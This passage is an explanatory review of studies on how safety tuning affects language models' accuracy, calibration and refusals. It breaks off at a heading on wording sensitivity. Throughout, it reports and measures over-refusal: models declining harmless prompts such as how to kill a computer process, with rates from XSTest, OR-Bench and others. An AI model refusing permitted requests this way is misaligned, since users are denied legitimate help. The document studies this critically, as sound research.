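Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models: three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They tested each model at the start, again after training it on the preferred answers from about 100,000 pairs, and a third time after applying either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm developers traditionally use for RLHF. The pairs came from an Anthropic collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless.

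| Test | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise immoral acts | Down 31% | Instruction tuning, then further gains from PPO or DPO |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Instruction tuning |
| Truthfulness | Down 25% | Instruction tuning |
| Leaking private details | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | No clear change | A slight rise in instruction tuning, then a fall |

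These are relative changes. The models missed 56.8% of the immoral acts at first, then 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Truthfulness is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. A hypothetical drop from 32% to 24% accuracy would be a 25% relative drop, and random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

The best and worst results in the table may have a common cause. The stereotype test asks the model whether it agrees with a biased statement, and every "yes" counts as bias. The morality test asks whether an act is against human morality. Every act in the test is, so every "no" counts as an error. A model that became more likely to say "yes" would therefore score as both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that the stereotype result arose because the helpfulness examples made the models more agreeable. This could also explain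 part of the improvement on the morality test.

The training data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the experiment can't show that safety examples lowered truthfulness. Most of the loss of truthfulness came from instruction tuning, when the models were learning to hold a conversation. The team expected larger models to show similar trends but did not test any.

### A thousand refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, came much closer to isolating the effect of safety data. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on worked solutions. They then trained all of its parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

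They did this with two kinds of refusal. In the short ones, the reasoning was always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. The long ones came from the SafeChain dataset and contained several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal.

To measure harm, the team asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

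| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with long refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Both kinds of refusal lowered accuracy on all three tests. With H₀ and H₁ for the rate of harmful answers before and after tuning, the accuracy lost per point of harm removed is

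(A₀ − A₁) / (H₀ − H₁).

With short refusals, the model lost 30.9 points of accuracy while harmful answers fell by 59.6 points, or about 0.52 points of accuracy per point of harm removed. With long refusals the ratio was 7.1 / 29.6 ≈ 0.24, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Compared with long refusals, short refusals removed another 30 points of harm and lowered accuracy by another 23.8 points, or about 0.79 per point. If that pattern is general, removing the last part of a model's harmful output lowers accuracy the most per point.

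The accuracy loss from tuning on long refusals is smaller and less certain. Nearly half of the drop in the average comes from a 10-point drop on AIME 2024, which is only three problems because the benchmark has 30. Tuning on short refusals clearly reduced accuracy, with the number of MATH-500 problems the model solved falling from 458 to 244.

Whether safety tuning reduced accuracy depends on which model is the baseline, because reasoning training had already raised both accuracy and harm. Compared with the original chat model, the version with long refusals is about 16 points more accurate and 14 points more harmful. The version with short refusals is less accurate than the chat model, so tuning on 1,000 examples more than reversed the accuracy gain from reasoning training on these tests.

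The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from Qwen models of the same size, this time measuring accuracy only on GPQA.

| Model | GPQA before | After short refusals | After long refusals | Harmful answers before | After short refusals | After long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
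| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Short refusals reduced GPQA accuracy by a similar amount each time for every point of harm removed (0.39, 0.34 and 0.52 points). The results for long refusals varied much more. The DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy, but its harm score improved by less than 9 points.

Huang and colleagues describe all three models as following the same trend, but LIMO-32B doesn't fit. Training on long refusals lowered its accuracy by 8 points and left it slightly more harmful than before. Losing accuracy without gaining safety suggests that some of the loss attributed to safety tuning is ordinary damage from further training. Training a control copy on unrelated data would have shown how much.

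### The dispute over SafeChain

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had reported that training on the SafeChain dataset made two reasoning models safer, preserved their mathematics and coding performance, and improved some scores. Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict this.

To make the dataset, Jiang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer 50,000 prompts five times each. They dropped every prompt where a safety classifier flagged any of the five answers, and kept one answer to each of the remaining 40,000. For comparison, they paired the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that doesn't write out long reasoning. They then trained two smaller DeepSeek models on each set.

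| Test | 7B before | 7B, SafeChain | 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 8B before | 8B, SafeChain | 8B, GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 79.5% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 86.6% | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 39.0% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 51.2% |
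| MBPP (code) | 38.9% | 49.7% | 48.9% | 28.3% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 17.4% |
| Safe answers, plain requests | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% | 46.6% | 62.3% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers, jailbreaks | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% | 48.8% | 62.8% | 97.2% |

The large gains are poor evidence that safety training improves reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 24 points on HumanEval after training on SafeChain, but it also gained 23 after training on the GPT-3.5 answers, which cut its LiveCodeBench score by more than half. More likely, the original model was failing HumanEval for a reason such as the format of its answers, and either kind of training fixed it. The other large gain, on AIME, was from 5 to 13 problems solved out of 30, with one attempt at each.

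Without those jumps, the SafeChain columns mostly show small changes in both directions, and the two papers' results conflict less than they appear to. The DeepSeek model in *Safety Tax* is the one most closely related to the two models Jiang's team trained, and its one-point loss on GPQA is only two questions. Long refusals caused larger losses in s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, which Jiang's team did not test.

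The training data differed as well. Huang's team used 1,000 harmful prompts from SafeChain, while 55% of the prompts in the full dataset are harmless. This could matter because a model trained only on refusals gets no practice at helping, but Huang's DeepSeek model was also trained only on harmful prompts and lost very little accuracy. A better explanation may be the one Huang and colleagues suggest, that a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers, so training on them changes other DeepSeek models less.

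In both papers, the training data that made models safest also reduced accuracy the most. After SafeChain training, the two smaller models still gave unsafe answers to 47% and 38% of plain harmful requests, and accuracy is easier to preserve when a model changes so little. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers brought the unsafe share below 5%, but LiveCodeBench scores fell by more than 20 points.

### Safety gains at a much lower cost

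Both teams trained their models to imitate written answers. Huang and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team has since tested this on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

One version of the training gave a reward of 1 if a safety classifier labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Another version also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. All the training prompts were harmful. The table shows results with the model's reasoning switched on.

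| Measure | Before | Safety reward only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 43.8% | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Refusals in the safety test | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.6% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.4% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| GPQA | 55.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |

With the safety-only reward, average accuracy on the last three tests fell by 1.3 points while the share of safe answers rose by 55.9 points. The model lost about 0.02 points of accuracy per point of safety gained. The equivalent loss with short refusals in *Safety Tax* was more than 20 times as large. The tests, judges and model sizes differ, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

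Safety tuning with the mixed reward lowered the model's score by 4.7 points on GPQA and about 2 on AIME, though the Qwen team describes the model as retaining high general capability. With reasoning switched off, no accuracy score changed by more than 1.3 points under either reward.

Training a model to imitate refusals doesn't have to make it much less accurate either. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) reused the short-refusal dataset from *Safety Tax* on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Updating every parameter made the models safer but less accurate, as before. LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it, made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases such as coding for the largest model.

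The refusals were the same in both runs, so learning to refuse can't by itself explain the loss. However, LoRA lost its advantage when applied to an ordinary instruction-tuned model instead of a reasoning model. The tests also covered only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a 2023 study of chat models without long reasoning, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, was the first to show that adding refusals of toxic prompts to the instruction-tuning data can make a model much safer without reducing its general ability. Those models learned to refuse and to help at the same time, whereas Huang's team taught refusal in a separate, later step. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reported good safety with little loss of reasoning ability in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models trained on safety examples they generated themselves.

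### Wrong answers and refused questions

A lower accuracy score can mean that the model gets more questions wrong, or that it declines to answer them. Most benchmarks give no credit in either case. Let ρ be the share of ordinary questions that a model refuses, and q its accuracy on the ones it answers. Then

A = (1 − ρ) · q.

If tuning changes these from ρ₀ and q₀ to ρ₁ and q₁, the change in accuracy splits into two parts:

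ΔA = −(ρ₁ − ρ₀) · q₀ + (1 − ρ₁) · (q₁ − q₀).

The first part comes from extra refusals and the second from changes in answer quality. The distinction matters to users because a wrong answer can mislead them, while a refusal only makes them look elsewhere. It also matters to developers because a model that can still answer correctly needs a different fix from one that no longer can.

The accuracy figures in *Safety Tax* don't separate refusals from wrong answers. If s1.1-32B had refused no questions before safety training and its answers had stayed just as good, it would have had to refuse 49% of the mathematics and science problems for its accuracy to fall from 63.4% to 32.5%. That rate is conceivable after training in which the sentence "I should not answer this question!" appeared 5,000 times. After training on long refusals, a refusal rate of 11% would have been enough to explain the drop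 in accuracy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training, so refusals could plausibly explain losses of that size.

The Qwen experiment shows that refusals needn't spread this far. The model trained on the safety-only reward refused 95% of prompts in the safety test but still solved as many AIME problems as before. An accuracy test that covers only math will therefore miss much of the usefulness that such a model has lost, because the loss is on prompts that look dangerous.

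Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, measured refusals and answer quality separately. They gave models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (range of the scale).

A perfect match scores 1. Of the 864 questions, 29 concern topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's results on those 29 questions changed during post-training. The last column is calculated from the other two and counts each refusal as zero.

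| Stage | Questions refused | Score of the answers given | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.543 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.545 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.429 |

From the first stage to the last, the model's answers improved slightly, which raised the overall score by 0.044, but extra refusals lowered it by 0.158. A tester who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the model had become less accurate.

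Refusals did not make the models look more accurate by removing questions they would have got wrong. Zahraei and colleagues checked this by looking at the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused. Across the models studied, the answers implied by these probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that the models gave freely. The difference is small, and the team warns that the measure works only in aggregate, because relabelling the options can change the result for a single question.

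This was also ordinary post-training, which includes more than safety tuning. Refusals almost doubled in the reinforcement-learning stage, for which the Allen Institute lists no safety dataset. This suggests that a model can refuse more often without being trained on examples of refusing.

### Confidence and invented facts

Reliability also includes calibration, and post-training does seem to harm it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the *Safety Tax* team) asked five open-weight base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer, and counted how often it was wrong while at least 95% confident.

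| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, assistant | Calibration error E, base | E, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
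| Qwen 3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The paper emphasises the number of confident errors, which rose 10- to 35-fold. That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the assistants were confident far more often and so had more chances to make such errors. The share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated here from the paper's counts, is a fairer measure. A well-calibrated model that is at least 95% confident should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, and all five assistants missed it by a wide margin.

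The paper's accuracy results are less trustworthy because they contradict each other. In the main comparison, the Mistral 7B base model gets 52.3% of all the questions right and the assistant gets 41.6%. In a breakdown by question set, the base model gets 28.5% on one set and 45.1% on the other, which can't average to 52.3%, and the assistant does better on both. The results therefore don't establish whether post-training made these models less accurate. Calibration is worse after post-training in both sets of figures.

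Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that developers wrap around each question to show who is speaking. The team removed the template for three assistants and recounted their confident errors.

| Model | Base | Assistant with chat template | Assistant without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

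*The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the weights, but its counts barely support that for Mistral and don't support it for Qwen or Llama. Without the template, 51% of the increase over the base model remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. Even so, every assistant made several times as many confident errors as its base model without the template, so changes in the weights explain some of the increase.

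The team also tested checkpoints from each stage of training for Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% in the base model to 8% after instruction tuning, 12% after DPO and 13% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Each stage made the model confident about more answers, including more wrong ones.

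These results concern post-training as a whole, so they don't show that safety examples make a model overconfident. In another run, the team trained Mistral 7B with DPO on general preference pairs, repeating the same data for ten passes. Between the first pass and the tenth, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, and calibration error rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Ten passes is far more than the single pass they used elsewhere, but the run shows that preference training can damage both accuracy and calibration without a special focus on safety.

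Reasoning training may also make a model less accurate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* covers several studies in which reasoning models invented facts more often than models without reasoning training, including on simple factual questions. In some of the studies, they were also worse at recognising that a question has no answer. A developer who adds reasoning training and safety tuning together, then compares the result with the old chat model, could easily blame safety tuning for errors that reasoning training caused.

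Conversely, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that training a model to be more factually accurate often weakened its refusals of harmful requests.

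## Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Training or instructing a model to refuse more readily usually makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The correlation between the two refusal rates is much weaker across different models, because models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Over-refusal is a reliability failure caused by a safety measure. If an assistant refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, a(x) = 0, as it would for a wrong answer, and the refusal protects nobody. A safety score doesn't reflect this loss, because h(x) = 0 whether the assistant answers or refuses.

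### Two error rates

Researchers measure the two errors as conditional probabilities:

- Over-refusal rate: ORR = P(refusal | harmless request)
- Harmful compliance rate: HCR = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

Suppose that two invented models each receive 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones.

| Invented model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmful answers | ORR | HCR |
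|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 44 | 2 | 4 | 4.0% | 8% |
| B | 72 | 10 | 2 | 38 | 7.6% | 76% |

Each model refuses 82 of the 1,000 requests, but B is worse on both measures, so the total refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. A model can answer a harmful request safely, for instance by correcting a hateful premise, so HCR isn't simply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse.

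### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so testers write harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten ways a prompt can look dangerous. Some use a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others put violence in a video game or ask about a historical event. Another 200 prompts are safe ones made harmful by small edits, such as asking how to kill "a person" instead of "a Python process". Without these harmful prompts, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score.

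Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions), Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violence in a safe context such as a game. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues say models over-refuse because they react to particular words instead of the meaning of the request.

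*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used Mixtral, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, to write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, leaving about 80,000 harmless prompts. A hard subset contains the 1,319 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes 655 harmful prompts to measure safety.

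Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues compared the voting models with human experts and estimated that up to 1.8% of the accepted prompts could be toxic. That would be about 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the hard subset contains. Prompts enter the hard subset because models refused them, so harmful ones are more likely to end up there, and some refusals counted as errors may be correct.

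The refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of the hard subset, but 11.12% of the full set in a later test.

### Both errors in 21 open-weight models

That later test comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, who measured both error rates in 21 open-weight models. They used OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about groups of people) and BOLD (harmless prompts based on Wikipedia), and collected 7.1 million responses. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The main results use the Llama judge. These are four of the models on OR-Bench:

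| Model | HCR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were about equally safe on this test. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to about two of the 655 harmful prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to about one. But Llama 3 refused roughly 8,900 harmless prompts, while Qwen 2.5 refused about 640. The DeepSeek model almost never refused a harmless prompt but gave harmful answers to three in ten harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures.

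Across the 21 models, the correlation between ORR and HCR was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict how it handles harmful requests.

Deniz and colleagues, however, report a correlation of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20) between their over-refusal and jailbreak scores. A higher over-refusal score on their scale means *fewer* wrong refusals, so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Cui and colleagues found a much stronger link among 32 older models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

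### Why the correlations differ

Much of the disagreement comes from a single model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation between the OR-Bench error rates that Al Hasan and Biswas published changes from −0.03 to about −0.40, almost the same as the figure from Deniz and colleagues. Here too, a negative correlation means a trade-off, because models with fewer wrong refusals gave more harmful answers. A rank correlation limits the influence of one extreme value without unfairly dropping an inconvenient model, and it is about −0.31 across all 21 models.

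Twenty-one models are also too few to rule out a link. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with a moderate trade-off, no trade-off, or the two errors moderately tending to occur together.

The kind of harmful request may also matter. Al Hasan and Biswas used undisguised requests, whereas the −0.39 correlation concerns jailbreaks. Deniz and colleagues found a weaker correlation with over-refusal, −0.22 (−0.40 to −0.02), for their safety alignment score, which mostly uses direct requests. This difference is plausible because a model that refuses at the slightest suspicion will refuse more disguised harmful requests. However, the two intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

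The −0.39 correlation also depends partly on one model family. Across the 42 models whose scores Deniz and colleagues list in full, the correlation is about −0.33. Without the five largest Qwen 3.5 models, which score almost alike on both tests, it is about −0.25.

On OR-Bench, ten of the 21 models have an HCR below 1%, but eight are above 8%. This rules out, for OR-Bench, a third possible explanation, that harmful compliance is too rare to correlate with anything. Al Hasan and Biswas say that ORR varies far more between models than HCR does, but this too depends on including Airavata. Among the other 20 models, ORR ranges from 0.04% to 11.12% and HCR from 0% to 29.71%.

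On ToxiGen, HCR really is close to zero, with 18 of the 21 models below 1%. The correlation is about +0.7, so models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to give more harmful answers. Airavata again has a large influence, and without it the correlation is about +0.4.

The 0.89 correlation from Cui and colleagues is higher partly because it compares refusal rates on harmful requests with refusal rates on harmless ones, and a model that tends to refuse anything will score high on both. HCR counts harmful answers instead, so a model that disputes the premise of a hateful question gets a good HCR without refusing. Cui and colleagues also used the hard subset, which exaggerates differences in over-refusal between models.

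### Readiness to refuse and ability to discriminate

A model that refuses more harmless requests may be readier to refuse, or it may be worse at recognising harm. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let R₁ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and R₀ the share of harmless ones. Then

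d′ = z(R₁) − z(R₀)

c = −½ · [z(R₁) + z(R₀)],

where z(R) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share R of the area below it. The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. It is zero if the model refuses both equally often. The second, c, measures the threshold for refusing, and a lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. Lowering the threshold reduces harmful compliance and increases over-refusal. Raising d′ allows both errors to fall.

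*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) has suitable data on six closed models from August 2026. The table gives their refusal rates on the hard subset of OR-Bench and on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, along with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, R₀ | Harmful prompts refused, R₁ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
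| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 98.4% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 94.2% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 91.6% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 9.9% | 71.2% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 82.2% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% | 59.7% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, though six models is a very small sample. The models differ mostly in how readily they refuse. But Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.6 sol on both measures, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

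The figures for Opus 5 leave out a filter that Anthropic runs in front of the model. The filter blocked another 17.4% of the harmless prompts and 34.6% of the harmful ones. Together, the model and filter stopped 23.6% of the harmless prompts and 94.3% of the harmful ones, which puts Opus 5 close to GPT-5 mini. Users see the combined result, but an open-weight model run without a filter has only its own refusals.

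Experiments on single models can isolate the effect of changing the refusal threshold. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be helpful and safe, and all four refused more harmful and harmless prompts, though in very different proportions. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

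*OPIUM* (2026) reports a similar result from strengthening the internal signal for refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B. Compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), increasing the strength of a similar intervention raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two rates was widest at moderate strength and closed as the model came close to refusing everything.

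These results help explain the inconsistent correlations across models. If the models in a sample differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, over-refusal and harmful compliance will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in how well they recognise harm, the correlation will be positive, because models that recognise it poorly, like Airavata, make both errors. If they differ in both ways, the correlation can be near zero even if every model faces a trade-off.

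### Models that do well on both

A model can have a low HCR without a high ORR. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 32B refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers. Of the other 20 models, only Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 32B refused fewer harmless prompts, and both gave harmful answers to around 15% of the harmful prompts.

Developers have also reduced over-refusal from one release to the next with very little increase in HCR. Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.67% of the harmless prompts, a third of the rate for Llama 3 8B. Its HCR was 0.46% compared with 0.30%, a difference of one answer. The two models are closer to each other than to DeepSeek's, which fits Al Hasan and Biswas's description of refusal behaviour as stable within a family. But their statistical test of that claim wasn't significant, and a threefold change in over-refusal matters to users.

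However, an excellent result on one pair of tests may not carry over to another. Qwen 2.5 7B made almost no errors of either kind on OR-Bench, which was too easy to expose its weaknesses. In *OPIUM*, the same model complied with 32.5% of the HarmBench requests before any intervention. It gave full answers to only 56.3% of a sample from FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and partial answers to some of the rest.

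### Over-refusal in recent models

XSTest has become too easy for the latest closed models. The six Jordan tested refused 0.4% to 2.8% of its safe prompts, but 6.2% to 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject. A developer who reports only XSTest could therefore claim to have solved over-refusal with a model that still refuses a large share of harder harmless prompts.

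Some open-weight models refuse far more harmless requests than others. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, the larger Qwen 3.5 models failed 57% to 63% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B failed 85%, though it scored 92.2 out of 100 on a version of XSTest that includes the unsafe prompts. Llama 3.3 70B failed only 5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but it is among the easier models to jailbreak, scoring 47.8 for jailbreak resistance compared with 91.9 for gpt-oss-120B.

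The American company Reflection AI released Beam, one of the newest open-weight models, in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over categories of harm and turns of conversation, so it fails to comply with almost one in five harmless requests. The company says no open-weight model that refuses or redirects more harmful requests is on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures.

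Failure rates like this come from tests built from borderline prompts, which are useful for comparing models but greatly overstate how often a typical user will be refused. Cui and colleagues report that prompts sampled at random from ordinary datasets rarely trigger refusals. A nurse asking about overdoses or a security researcher asking about malware is likely to be refused more often than a typical user.

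### How much depends on the judge

Judges agree much more on what counts as a refusal than on what counts as harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, for example, the Llama judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, while the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. The judges disagreed most about answers that combined some help with a disclaimer.

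This is another reason to distrust the near-zero correlation, because errors in measuring HCR pull any correlation towards zero. If the judges' disagreement were purely random error, a true correlation of −0.39 would appear as −0.39 × √(0.990 × 0.356) ≈ −0.23.

To find out which judge was better, Al Hasan and Biswas had one author label 50 XSTest cases on which the judges disagreed. The human labels matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These figures can't both be right, since a single label can't match two judges who disagree. The paper also reports elsewhere that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to inspect. The check therefore gives no good reason to prefer the Llama judge's harm ratings.

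Over-refusal rates also depend on the scoring method. A simple way to count refusals is to search for phrases like "I can't help with that". Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, while LLM judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted refusals for Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model words its refusals more conversationally.

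Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order on over-refusal, even when both use LLM judges. Jordan and Deniz's team each ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 1,319 hard OR-Bench prompts. In Jordan's test, GPT-5 mini refused 25.9% of the prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8%. In the test by Deniz's team, GPT-5 mini failed about 34% and Haiku 4.5 failed about 19%. The tests used different judges and sampling settings, and either provider may have changed its service between them.

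## Does tuning make a model more sensitive to how a request is worded?

Tuning makes a model more sensitive to wording in some tests and less sensitive in others. When a request forbids commas or a common word, tuned assistants give much less thorough answers, while their base models' answers change little. But when a tester blocks the words a model is most likely to use, most tuned models keep far more of their correct arithmetic answers than base models do. Studies of ordinary paraphrases also have mixed results. Most of this research tests instruction tuning or post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety examples.

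### Three kinds of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" to mean three abilities that tuning could change separately. Let r(x) = 1 if the model refuses request x and 0 if it doesn't. As before, a is the score for a correct answer and h is the score for a harmful one.

- Stable task answers: the model answers an ordinary request equally well however the user words it, and whatever small constraint the user adds. The flip rate F(a) measures this.
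- Stable refusal decisions: the model refuses every wording of a request or none of them. F(r) measures this.
- Jailbreak resistance: the model stays safe under attack. F(h) measures this.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse any request that mentions killing. Fewer violent jailbreaks will work, but the model will now refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process while still explaining how to "stop" one. Its refusals have become more sensitive to wording, though its answers to arithmetic questions need not change.

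Randomness complicates all three measurements. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so two identical requests can get different decisions. If a model refuses a request with probability p, two attempts at the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p = 0.9. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester must either turn off the randomness or subtract the flip rate for identical requests.

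### Banning a comma

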